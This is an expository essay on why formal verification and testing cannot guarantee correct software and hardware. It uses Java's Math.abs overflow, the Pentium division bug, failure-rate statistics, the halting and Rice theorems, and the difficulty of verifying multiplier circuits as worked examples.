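# The limits of formal verification in ordinary software and hardware, and what they imply for advanced AI

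## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets its specification for every input and state that the mathematics covers. The specification is a written description of what the program or circuit must do. Because the proofs are long and tedious, software tools check them and often find them. Engineers use formal verification mostly where the consequences of failure are severe. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than thirty verified systems in use, including software for a British nuclear power station, an airport shuttle in Paris and air traffic control.

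Formal verification has real achievements, including seL4, a verified kernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart), CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, and HACL\*, a verified library of cryptographic routines. Huang and colleagues consider it settled that industry can use formal verification, and ask instead how large a system it can handle and at what extra cost. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who spent the first twelve years of his career on the subject, is more reserved. He calls seL4 and CompCert islands of success in a field that for a long time had very little practical impact. The two judgements are compatible, because industry may be able to use formal verification and still rarely do so.

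A program that has been proved correct can still go wrong, as even a one-line function can show.

### An absolute-value function

Suppose a programmer needs the absolute value of a whole number, and the one requirement is that the result must never be negative. A simple function returns −x if x is less than zero and x otherwise.

The proof takes two lines. If x < 0, the result is −x, which is positive. If x ≥ 0, the result is x itself, which is not negative. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many integers. The beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses almost exactly this function. The user writes the condition `0 <= y` beside the function, where y is the result, and the verifier proves it automatically.

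Java's standard library has the same function, called Math.abs. Its body in OpenJDK, the open-source project behind Java, is the single line `return (a < 0) ? -a : a;`, which is the rule above in Java's notation. Yet OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a proposal to extend the library, describes it as "surprising, but true" that Math.abs returns a negative number for one input.

The reason is how the machine stores numbers. A Java integer of this type occupies 32 bits, which allow 2³² = 4,294,967,296 patterns. Half of them represent negative numbers, and the other half represent zero and the positive numbers. Because zero takes up one pattern, the range runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and +2,147,483,648 has no pattern. To negate a number, the computer flips every bit and adds one. The pattern for −2,147,483,648 is a 1 followed by thirty-one 0s. Flipping it gives a 0 followed by thirty-one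 1s, and adding one carries all the way to the left, which restores the original pattern. The Java language specification, under *15.14.4 Unary Minus Operator -*, prescribes this result and adds that the program throws no exception, so nothing alerts the caller. Every other negative number has a positive counterpart in range, so the claim "the result is never negative" fails for only one of the 4,294,967,296 inputs.

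The two-line proof is valid for the integers, but its first line, that −x is positive whenever x is negative, is false for 32-bit words. A claim of correctness therefore has three parts. The specification is the requirement, here that result ≥ 0. The model is the mathematical description of the program, the machine and their surroundings that the proof uses, and here it treats x as an integer of unlimited size. The proof is the argument that the program, as modelled, meets the specification. Changing only the model can make a theorem false, even if the program text and the specification stay the same.

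Blanchard (2020), in *Introduction to C program proof with Frama-C and its WP plugin*, shows the same problem in C. He uses Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, to check that the result is at least zero, and the tool marks the condition as proved. When he turns on a further check for run-time errors, the tool fails to prove that the negation stays within range, because the negation of the smallest number exceeds the largest. The mark beside the original condition then changes to show that its proof depends on an unproved assumption. Blanchard fixes this by adding a precondition, a requirement on the input that every caller must meet, which allows any number except the smallest. The proof then holds for machine numbers too, but it must now be proved for each caller that it never passes the smallest number to the function.

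Good tools make the choice of model visible. Verus, a verifier for Rust, has separate types for mathematical integers of any size and for the machine's fixed-width integers, as Verus' *Integer types* explains. Anyone who writes a specification has to pick one. They can still pick the wrong one, but the choice is written down in the specification.

### Testing, verification and validation

Testing runs the program on some inputs and compares the results with what they should be. A tester who tried Math.abs on a million random inputs would have about one chance in 4,300 of meeting the bad one. An experienced tester would do much better, because trying the extremes of a range is standard practice, but that is to know in advance where the trouble sits. Blanchard and Donaldson both quote the classic remark on this by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that tests can reveal bugs and can never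 establish that none are left. Verification in the sense of proof covers all the inputs of the model at once, without running the program. (Software companies often use the word "verification" for testing, Huang and colleagues point out; in what follows it always means proof.)

Validation is the separate task of checking whether a program that meets its specification is what anyone wanted. Suppose a programmer wants an absolute value function but specifies only that the result is never negative. A function that ignores its input and always returns 0 meets this specification, as do countless other useless functions. Dafny's guide makes this substitution, and the verifier correctly accepts it. To exclude such functions, the specification must also require the result to equal either x or −x, where x is the input. Together, the two conditions allow only the absolute value.

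Math.abs is a subtler case. Its documentation in the OpenJDK source states that for the most negative number the result is that same negative number, so by that standard the function has no bug. But a catalogue of common Java mistakes in the source repository of Chromium, the open-source browser project, describes how programmers apply Math.abs to a random integer to make it positive and once in a long while get a negative number anyway. The Java developers left the function alone and added a new one in Java 15, absExact, which stops with an error on that input. A proof can show that a function returns a negative number or that it stops with an error, but which is better depends on the program that calls it. An error may well be better in an online shop, but it may be worse in a control loop that must never halt.

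Blanchard draws much the same boundary. Proof can rule out programs that break the rules of their programming language or depart from their specification. The specification's author must still make sure it matches what they meant, although Blanchard adds that other formal techniques can search a specification for gaps.

### How the tools work

Verification tools fall into three broad families, which differ in how much of the work they leave to people.

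A model checker works by exhaustion. It searches all reachable states of a model for one that violates the specification. If it finds one, it reports the path that leads there, which is called a counterexample. For the absolute-value function the search is small enough to carry out literally, one input at a time. Most programs have far too many states for that, so the tool works on a simplified model. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that replaces every integer by a single yes-or-no value: "no" for zero, "yes" for anything else. With a suitable simplification, any violation in the program also shows up in the model, so a search that finds nothing is conclusive. A search that finds something may not be. Let m be 1 and n be 2, and let the claim be that m and n differ. Both become "yes", the model checker reports that they are equal, and someone has to refine the model before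 the false alarm goes away. (For the absolute value this particular simplification would be useless, since it discards the sign.)

Solver-based verifiers such as Dafny and Frama-C require more work from the user, who writes conditions into the program stating what must hold before a function runs, what must hold afterwards, and what stays true on every round of a loop. The tool turns the program and its conditions into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether a formula can be true. Usually the solver searches for a counterexample. To prove that an absolute-value function never returns a negative number, it checks whether any x satisfies either "x < 0 and −x < 0" or "x ≥ 0 and x < 0". Over the integers, no x satisfies either formula, so the proof is finished. Over 32-bit words, x = −2,147,483,648 satisfies the first, which reveals a bug. Often, though, the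 solver runs out of time without an answer. According to Dafny's guide, either the code and the conditions disagree, or they agree and the tool was unable to find the proof, and it can be hard to tell which.

With a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (called Coq until 2025), the user writes a proof in a formal language and the machine checks every step. Donaldson sees an advantage in this because the argument can be as intricate as the program requires, provided someone has the time and patience to write it. A language model may now write the proof instead of a person. In Rocq, each statement corresponds to a type and each proof to an expression of that type, so checking a proof amounts to checking that the expression has the right type. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) describes how the user's commands only build this expression, which a separate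 component then checks.

That component is the kernel, the small core of a proof assistant that makes the final check on whether a proof is valid. The rest of the software may be large and full of faults, but if it produces an invalid proof, the kernel will reject it, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. The principle that a small checker should check every proof is named after the Dutch mathematician de Bruijn. The size of the checker varies a good deal. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) puts the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, at several hundred lines of code, and finds no kernel in most of the 27 other systems it lists.

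### Soundness, completeness and trust

A verification method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false in the model, and complete if it proves every property that is true in the model. Either is trivial to achieve without the other, since a tool can be sound by rejecting every property or complete by accepting every one.

Practical verifiers aim for soundness (accepting no false claims) and give up completeness (proving every true one). Suppose the only condition on an absolute-value function is that its result is not negative, and code that calls the function asserts that the absolute value of 3 is 3. The assertion is true, but Dafny cannot prove it, because when it checks the calling code it uses only the conditions attached to the function and ignores the body. Dafny's designers chose this so that the tool could check each function separately and finish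 in reasonable time. Rejecting a true claim annoys the programmer but endangers nobody, while accepting a false one would be much worse.

Soundness is also relative to the model. Dafny's proof that an absolute value is never negative holds for unbounded integers. Java's Math.abs returns a negative number for the smallest int, but this doesn't contradict the proof, because Java's ints have a fixed width.

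The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for a proof's guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of how engineers build verified software, traces the concept to John Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. Some authors use the term for the kernel of the proof assistant alone, but the wider sense is more useful because a program can fail through anything it rests on. Huang and colleagues list these things for the HACL\* library. The verifier that checked the library, the tool that translates it into C, and the Linux system underneath are all unproved, although the library itself and CompCert, which can compile it, have proofs. A solver-based verifier normally adds its solver to the trusted computing base, and solvers are much bigger than a kernel of a few hundred lines.

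### From "proved" to "behaves as wanted"

Huang and colleagues state the general point plainly: any success in verification is relative to a specification and to hypotheses. They avoid the phrase "bug-free" altogether, because to earn it one would have to show that the specification is right and complete, that the model agrees with the code, and that the compiler preserves the code's meaning. Put as an argument, the step from a proof to a reliable system looks like this:

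1. Someone can obtain, at a bearable cost, a proof that the model meets the specification.
2. The specification captures what people want from the system.
3. The model matches what actually runs.
4. The checker that accepted the proof is sound.
5. Therefore, the system behaves as wanted.

The argument is valid. If the checker is sound, an accepted proof means that the model meets the specification. If the model also matches what runs, the running system meets the specification, and if the specification captures what people want, the system does what they want. So when a verified system misbehaves, at least one of premises 2 to 4 was false. If premise 1 fails, there is no theorem, and the engineers have to rely on testing and judgement.

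Premises 2 and 3 resist proof in principle because each compares a formal object with something that is not formal, an intention in one case and a physical machine in the other. Engineers can move the boundary between what is proved and what is assumed. A verified compiler, for instance, replaces an assumption about compilation with a theorem but leaves an assumption about the processor. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a small team's account of building hardware with proofs written by an AI model, shows where the boundary now is. No human reads the proofs. Lean's kernel checks them, and reviewers need only confirm that each proof passed and that its statement is the intended one. This applies to the step from the specification to the design files. For later steps towards the circuit, the team had to use separate automatic checks that two descriptions are equivalent,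 because as of August 2026 there was no general way to import Verilog, a language for describing circuits, into Lean.

If a proof rests on a false premise, it no longer guarantees that the program is correct, though the program may still work. The integer model of Math.abs is wrong, for example, but the function still returns a non-negative number for every input except one. The error is very rare if inputs are random, but an attacker who can choose the input can trigger it deliberately.

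## Why testing cannot cover every condition

A tester running a billion tests a second could try Math.abs on all of its 4.3 billion possible inputs in just over four seconds. But each additional input multiplies the number of cases. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ × 2⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ cases, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Testing them all at the same speed would take about 10²² years, hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe.

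Programs that do several things at once have a further problem, because their results can depend on timing. Suppose three threads (parts of a program that run side by side) take ten steps each. Each thread keeps its own steps in order, but the computer may interleave the threads in any way. The number of possible orders is 30! / (10! × 10! × 10!), about 5.6 trillion, even if the input never changes. A billion tests a second would get through them in an hour and a half. With twenty steps per thread there are about 5.8 × 10²⁶ orders, and the same tester would need 18 billion years. The tester usually can't choose the order either, since the operating system does that, so a test may repeat a harmless order thousands of times and never hit the one that fails. (Model checkers face the same growth, under the name of state explosion.)

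Testers therefore take a sample, and what matters is how much a sample can show.

### What a failure-free run shows

Software can meaningfully be given a failure rate even though it does not wear out. Butler and Finelli explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA. A program's faults are there from the start, but the inputs it receives from its surroundings are unpredictable, so failures occur at random times.

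Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). Engineers want to show that the rate is below some target p. If it were p or higher, the system would have at most a chance of e^(−pt) of getting through the test. For a confidence of C, they need that chance to be no more than 1 − C. Setting e^(−pt) = 1 − C gives

t = −ln(1 − C) / p

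To show with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand hours, engineers must run it without a failure for −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, times that long. That is 4,600 hours, or about six months. Aviation has much stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli give the usual limit for life-critical systems as a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take 4.6 billion hours of testing, or about 525,000 years.

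Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli calculate the expected wait for a single failure when the target failure probability is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. The wait is about 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies.

One proposed shortcut is to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, then use it to predict the rate after later fixes. Butler and Finelli fit such a curve to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 over six recorded stages. On that curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than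 the last.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. For very reliable software, even a longer experiment could not show that failures are independent. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure.

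Systems that rarely receive inputs take much less time to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even the ten-hour target needs only about 1.3 years of testing. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them takes far longer.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit for ultra-high dependability in the same year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". The safety standard IEC 61508 nonetheless highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, with the caveat that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

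### What better tests and prior evidence add

The calculation so far assumes that testers choose inputs at random and know nothing else about the system. They can instead choose inputs deliberately and use other knowledge of the system.

Besides trying the extremes of a range, testers can sort inputs into classes. If a program treats every input in a class the same way, one test can stand for the whole class. But that assumption is itself a claim about every input in the class, and if it is wrong, the tests will miss the exceptions.

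Engineers can use Bayes' theorem to combine prior evidence with test results. Suppose their initial beliefs about the failure rate λ follow a curve proportional to e^(−λt₀). After t hours without a failure, the curve becomes proportional to e^(−λ(t₀ + t)), and their confidence that the rate is below p is 1 − e^(−p(t₀ + t)). This is the earlier formula with t₀ added to the test time, so the prior evidence counts as t₀ hours of testing already passed. That can save a lot of testing when the target is modest. For the one-in-a-billion target, though, t₀ and t must still add up to 4.6 billion hours, and a year of testing adds fewer than 9,000, so nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior, and hence from whatever arguments about the design support it.

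A proof could be such an argument. But Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can compare formal verification with other methods at this level of reliability, so the case for proof must also rest on reasoning or extrapolation.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993. In June 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed inconsistencies in his calculations with prime numbers, and by late October he had traced them to division errors in the chip.

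The Pentium divides much as people do by hand, one digit of the quotient at a time, but in base 4. At each step it has a remainder p and a divisor d, scaled to lie between 1 and 2. It picks a digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, subtracts q × d from p, and multiplies the result by 4 to get the next remainder. Because the next digit can be negative, it can correct one that was slightly too large. The chip therefore doesn't need the exact digit and can look up a suitable one in a table, using only the leading bits of p and d.

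This tolerance has a limit. Edelman (1997) explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that p must stay between −8/3 × d and 8/3 × d. The remaining digits can account for at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3 times the divisor, so if p leaves this range, the chip can never recover the right answer.

The table has 2,048 cells, and the cells beyond the limit hold 0 because no remainder should reach them. In the faulty chips, some cells inside the limit held 0 when they should have held 2. Accounts at the time gave the number as five. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the pattern of transistors off the chip under a microscope and found 16 such cells, only five of which can affect a division.

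The best-known failure is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. Coe, in *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, tells how he predicted it. A chip designer who had no Pentium, he worked out the division method from a list of 23 failing reciprocals that another user had posted online, and then confirmed his prediction on a machine in a computer shop. After scaling, the dividend is about 1.0004 and the divisor is just under 1.5. Applying the rule above gives these steps:

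| Step | Remainder p | Digit q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.9942 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.9065 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.6259 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.5036 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.9857 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.9427 | 0 (should be 2) |

At step 9 the remainder is 3.9427, still within the limit of just under 4, and the correct digit is 2. The table gave 0, so the chip subtracted nothing and multiplied the remainder by 4 to get 15.7709. Numbers this large overflow the chip's register, as Pratt (1995) explains in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*. The register's range is −8 to 8, so 15.7709 became −0.2291, a loss of 16. The chip had multiplied by 4 nine times by then, so on the scale of the original dividend the loss is 16 / 4⁹ × 2²² = 256. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* gives the same figure. The correct quotient is 1.33382044…, but the Pentium returned 1.33373906…, and multiplying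 that by the divisor gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too low.

Five of the 2,048 cells in the Pentium's division lookup table are bad, but only about one random division in nine billion fails. Edelman proves that a calculation can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only if the divisor has six 1s in a row at particular positions.

Intel said that a script had left out some entries when copying the table to the chip. Shirriff doubts this because the missing entries are consistent with a mathematical mistake. The chip estimates p from its leading bits, and the estimate can be one cell too low, so the designers had to lower some boundaries in the table by 1/8. They seem to have also lowered the top boundary, which should have stayed where it was. Pratt had suspected this in 1995. The Pentium had a built-in circuit for testing the table, but it only checked the table against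 the intended values, which were themselves wrong.

Intel and IBM disagreed sharply about how often users would meet the bug. In Intel's own study, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*, Sharangpani and Barton (1994) estimated once in 27,000 years for an average user, assuming 1,000 divisions a day and treating all bit patterns as equally likely. IBM Research (1994) estimated once every 24 days, arguing that everyday arithmetic produces dangerous divisors unusually often. For example, 4.1 − 1.1 comes out in binary as a number with a long run of 1s instead of exactly 3. IBM's estimated error rate per division was about 90 times Intel's, but IBM also assumed 4,200 times as many divisions a day, so most of the disagreement was about how much people use spreadsheets.

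IBM sold a competing processor, and Shirriff finds IBM's analysis contrived. He knows of nobody except Nicely who noticed the bug in real use. Yet Pratt found a far higher error rate when he divided whole numbers below 100 after subtracting a millionth from each. One in 400 of these divisions was wrong by at least one part in a million. A failure rate measured on one kind of input may be a very poor guide to the rate on another, and the formula for test time does not correct for this.

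At first, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December 1994, and a week later Intel offered everyone a replacement, which cost the company $475 million.

Pratt estimates that a Pentium doing nothing but random divisions would hit this bug every 75 minutes, and Intel's own tests did find it in May 1994, when the chip was already on sale. But tests designed around the table could miss it. Pratt observes that engineers will not write a test for a cell they believe no calculation can reach.

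A proof can check the table itself, which has only 2,048 cells, whereas there are about 2 × 10³¹ pairs of double-precision numbers to divide (ignoring their exponents, which don't affect the bug). The proof has to show that the digit in each cell a calculation can reach keeps the next remainder within the limit. Edelman describes an automatic check of this kind by Bryant, though he was unsure whether it would work on the Pentium's table as it stood. Intel engineers also joined Coe and others to write software that avoided the bug, and MathWorks reports that the group set out to prove the software correct. Whenever the divisor might trigger the bug, the software multiplied both numbers by 15/16, which leaves the quotient unchanged but moves the divisor to a safe part of the table.

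Proofs by hand are less reassuring. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, has claimed that the Pentium's engineers had an incorrect proof that a late change to the table was safe. Shirriff rejects the story because in it the table comes from an earlier chip, which had no such table. But Pratt thinks that checking a proof by hand can be worse than not checking it at all, because people who have checked a proof themselves see less need to have a machine check it.

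### Errors that survive heavy use

Errors can also survive wide use, which is itself a kind of testing. TimSort, a sorting algorithm in the standard libraries of Python and Java, had been in use for years when the team behind KeY, a verifier for Java programs, found a bug in it while trying to prove it correct. In *Software is Infrastructure*, Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) count this among the successes of formal methods, and quote Amazon engineers on a bug in the company's DynamoDB database that had passed "extensive design reviews, code reviews, and testing".

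Fuzzing, which automatically tests a program on very large numbers of generated inputs, is the strongest practical alternative to proof. Donaldson turned to it after years in formal methods because it worked on systems with millions of lines of code and found bugs that developers wanted to fix. He adds that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how reliable the program already is as on how good the fuzzer is. A fuzzer may find nothing because the program has no bugs, or because earlier fuzzing already caught the easy ones and only harder ones remain.

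Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old security flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video. The flaw was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Tests can miss such a flaw because each run of a line tries only one set of values. Any test of Math.abs, for instance, runs its only line, but only one input makes it fail. The five million figure comes from Anthropic's announcement promoting its model, but FFmpeg's developers have since fixed the flaw. The discovery is a reason not to rely on tests alone, but it is not a success for formal verification, since an AI model found the flaw and Anthropic mentions no proof.

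## Why no method can verify every program

A proof can cover the cases that tests leave untried, but no tool can prove, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. This follows from a theorem Alan Turing published in 1937. He showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

### The halting theorem

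Suppose somebody has written a program called Halts, which takes the text of any program p and any input x. It always finishes, and it returns "yes" if p eventually stops on x and "no" if p runs forever. A program's text is itself data, so p can receive its own text as input. That makes it possible to write another program, Contrary, which takes a text p and does this:

1. Run Halts on p, with p's own text as the input.
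2. If the result is "yes", loop forever.
3. If the result is "no", stop.

Now suppose Contrary runs on its own text. If it stops, Halts must have returned "no", which wrongly means that Contrary runs forever on this input. If it runs forever, Halts must have returned "yes", which is also wrong. Halts is wrong in either case, so a Halts that is always right cannot exist.

A real tool could avoid the mistake by running forever without answering. Contrary would then wait at step 1 forever. Anyone who trusts the tool can work out that Contrary never stops, even though the tool cannot report it. The tool's maker could add a special rule for Contrary, but someone could then write a new version of Contrary that the improved tool could not handle.

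Turing ruled out a single procedure that gets every case right. The theorem does not produce a program whose behaviour nobody can ever determine, because for any single program and input, either "yes" or "no" is correct, and a useless tool that always gives that answer gets the case right.

### Rice's theorem

Stopping is only one kind of behaviour, but Henry Rice showed in his doctoral dissertation of 1951 that the same limit holds for nearly every other kind. Take the absolute-value function again, this time on integers of unlimited size. Suppose a tool could tell, for any program, whether it computes absolute values. To find out whether some program p stops on an input x, write a wrapper T that takes a number n and does two things:

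1. Run p on x and throw the result away.
2. Return the absolute value of n.

If p stops on x, T always reaches the second step and computes absolute values, but if p runs forever on x, T never returns anything. So T computes absolute values exactly when p stops on x, and the tool's answer about T would also answer the halting question for p and x. This only requires writing out T's text, which always takes a finite time, and not running T.

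Nothing here depends on absolute values. Take any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. A program that never returns anything either has the property or lacks it. If it lacks it, pick a program B that has it, and let the second step of T run B on n. T then has the property exactly when p stops on x. (If the program that returns nothing has the property, pick a B that lacks it and swap the answers.)

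In this theorem, a program's "behaviour" means only which result, if any, it returns for each input. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it obeys the typing rules of its language, which a compiler can check in every case. It also does not cover questions with a time limit. For example, one can find out whether a program stops on a given input within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps.

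### What a verifier has to give up

No general verifier can be sound (accept no false claims), complete (prove every true one) and certain to finish. Such a verifier could decide, for every program, whether it meets its specification, which Rice's theorem rules out.

A verifier that is allowed to run forever can be both sound and complete for some properties but not for others. One can confirm that p stops on x by running it and waiting. This method is sound and complete, though it never finishes if p doesn't stop. No comparable method can confirm that p never stops on x. If one existed, one could run it alongside p, and one of the two would eventually finish, which would solve the halting problem. Most safety requirements also state that something never happens, for instance that a program never writes outside its own memory. For requirements like these, a sound verifier misses some true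 claims however long it runs.

This limit also applies to proofs that people write themselves in a proof assistant. Suppose every program that never stops had a proof of that fact in Lean. A computer could then generate all possible texts in order of length and have Lean's kernel check each one until it found the proof. This would confirm, for every program that never stops, that it never stops, and no method can do that. So if Lean's logic is sound, some programs run forever but have no proof in Lean that they do. Mathematicians can add axioms to gain some of the missing proofs, but the same argument applies to the enlarged system as long as it is sound and a machine can check its proofs.

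Contrary is an artificial program, and one might hope that only artificial programs cause trouble. The following loop is neither long nor artificial. It starts from a positive whole number n:

```
while n is not 1:
    if n is even, replace n by n / 2
    otherwise, replace n by 3n + 1
```

The Collatz loop takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop stops for every starting number, and nobody has proved it or found an exception. To show that a loop ends, a verifier such as Dafny needs a quantity that shrinks on every round and cannot fall below zero. For a loop that counts down from n, that quantity is n, but nobody has found one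 that works for the Collatz loop.

A tool that could verify every program would have to settle the Collatz question, along with any open problem that someone can write as a search for a counterexample. The halting theorem doesn't make the Collatz question unanswerable, because the question concerns a single program, and a mathematician may still settle it.

### Finite computers

Both theorems assume a computer with unlimited memory, so they don't strictly apply to real computers, which have a fixed amount. A machine with s possible states that receives no further input must either stop or repeat a state within s steps. If it repeats a state, it will loop forever, so running it for s steps is enough to determine whether it stops. A laptop could do this for every starting value of a Collatz loop on 32-bit numbers. The result would apply only to 32-bit arithmetic, where 3n + 1 can overflow,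 and would leave the conjecture open.

The number of states, s, can be too large to check exhaustively. A system with 100 on-off variables has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Visiting them all at a billion states a second would take 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A single kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and so about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. This growth is called state explosion, because each added on-off variable doubles the number of states and each added component multiplies it.

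Verification remains hard even without loops or memory. Consider a circuit with n on-off inputs and one output, and ask whether any input turns the output on. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every circuit. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, although nobody has proved it. Verifying a neural network involves the same kind of difficulty. For real machines, then, the limit is the amount of computation required. This is a weaker limit than undecidability, because a method that is impractical in the worst case may still work well on the circuits and programs that engineers actually build.

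### Ways to shrink the search

Model checkers can describe whole sets of states instead of listing each one. The condition "the first variable is on" covers half of the 2¹⁰⁰ states at once. Such conditions are often stored in ordered decision diagrams. As *Upper and lower bounds on the OBDD-width of a special integer multiplication* (Qin, 2026) defines it, such a diagram tests the variables one at a time, always in the same order, and follows one arrow for 0 and another for 1 until it reaches an answer. Software reduces the diagram by merging identical parts and deleting any test whose two arrows lead to the same place. A diagram that determines whether an odd number of 100 variables are on needs only 199 tests, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd. For a given order the reduced diagram is unique, so two circuits compute the same function exactly when their diagrams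 match. The method's weakness is that the reduced diagram is not guaranteed to be small.

Abstraction replaces the model with a coarser one, such as the earlier one that records only whether each integer is zero, and this leads to false alarms. Engineers also simplify models by hand. In *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, Pouarz and Agrawal describe work on Arm processors in which they reduced the huge memory arrays of a branch predictor (a component that guesses which instructions come next) to a size of 16. A proof about the small version applies to the large one only if the size makes no difference, which must be shown separately.

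A bounded search examines every behaviour up to a fixed number of steps and ignores the rest. It is good at finding bugs, but a search of the first 1,000 rounds of a loop will miss an error in round 1,001, so it is a proof only if someone can show that nothing new happens after the bound. Where there is a natural bound, the method can be very effective. *Verifying Non-friendly Formal Verification Designs* (2024) compares three tools on an industrial error-correcting circuit with 64-bit data. CBMC, a bounded model checker, took one second, a property checker took almost four and a half hours, and a commercial equivalence checker ran out of time. Differences this large are common, and it is hard to predict which tool will suit a problem.

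### Multiplication and division

Multiplication is a classic hard case. Bryant proved in 1991 that a decision diagram for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs at least 2^(n/8) tests, whatever the order of the variables. That is only 256 tests for 64-bit numbers, but in 2005 Woelfel raised the bound to 2^(n/2)/61, which is about 70 million for 64-bit numbers and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for 128-bit numbers.

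Qin explains the reasoning behind bounds like these. After a diagram has read some of the input bits, two different sets of values for those bits must lead to different places if some way of filling in the remaining bits gives different answers for the two. If they led to the same place, the diagram would give the same answer for both. The diagram therefore needs at least as many places as there are partial inputs that affect the final answer in different ways. A diagram for addition that reads the two numbers together from the right only has to keep track of whether the earlier digits produced a carry. Multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the diagram has to keep track of far more.

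These bounds apply only to decision diagrams, but general-purpose solvers also do badly on multipliers. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes a benchmark in which a solver must determine whether two multiplier circuits, usually 16-bit, ever give different results. The baseline solver solved none of the four validation problems, and versions specialised for the task did no better. Trying all 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit inputs is possible in principle, but simulating a detailed circuit design is slow. Pouarz and Agrawal put the processor time for exhaustively simulating an operation on two 16-bit inputs at 150 days, or about 330 cases a second.

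Algebra does much better, because it uses the fact that the circuit is supposed to multiply. The idea, as *Divider verification using symbolic computer algebra and ddco* (2023) explains, is to write the specification as a polynomial and work backwards through the circuit from its outputs to its inputs. A circuit that adds two bits x and y shows how this works. It produces a sum bit s and a carry bit c, and it is correct if 2c + s − x − y = 0. The carry gate computes c = xy, and the sum gate computes s = x + y − 2xy. Substituting these gives

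2xy + (x + y − 2xy) − x − y = 0

so the circuit is correct for all inputs. For a multiplier, one starts with the output minus the product of the inputs and replaces one gate after another. If the circuit is right, everything cancels in the end, although the polynomial may grow enormously on the way.

*Avoiding Big Integers* (2026) compares an algebraic tool, TalisMan2.0, with earlier tools on 207 correct multipliers of 32 to 128 bits. One of the tools failed on 19 of them, 14 of which have the same adder design in their last stage. Results depend heavily on such internal details. *ReVEAL* (2025) reports that checking one optimised 128-bit multiplier took 0.69 seconds, while checking another that computes the same function took 82 minutes.

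When no tool can verify a whole circuit at once, engineers can divide the proof into parts. Arm's multiplier was too hard for the equivalence checker that Pouarz and Agrawal used, so they first proved it correct for the case in which all but the lowest two bits of one factor are 0. They then let one more bit vary at a time. A new bit in position N adds either nothing or the other factor shifted N places to the left, so they had only that one addition to check at each stage. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format for fractional numbers, the proof took 99 separate jobs and about four hours. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) instead uses automatic solvers for arithmetic small enough for them and structured proofs in Lean for arithmetic above what it calls the "multiplier wall".

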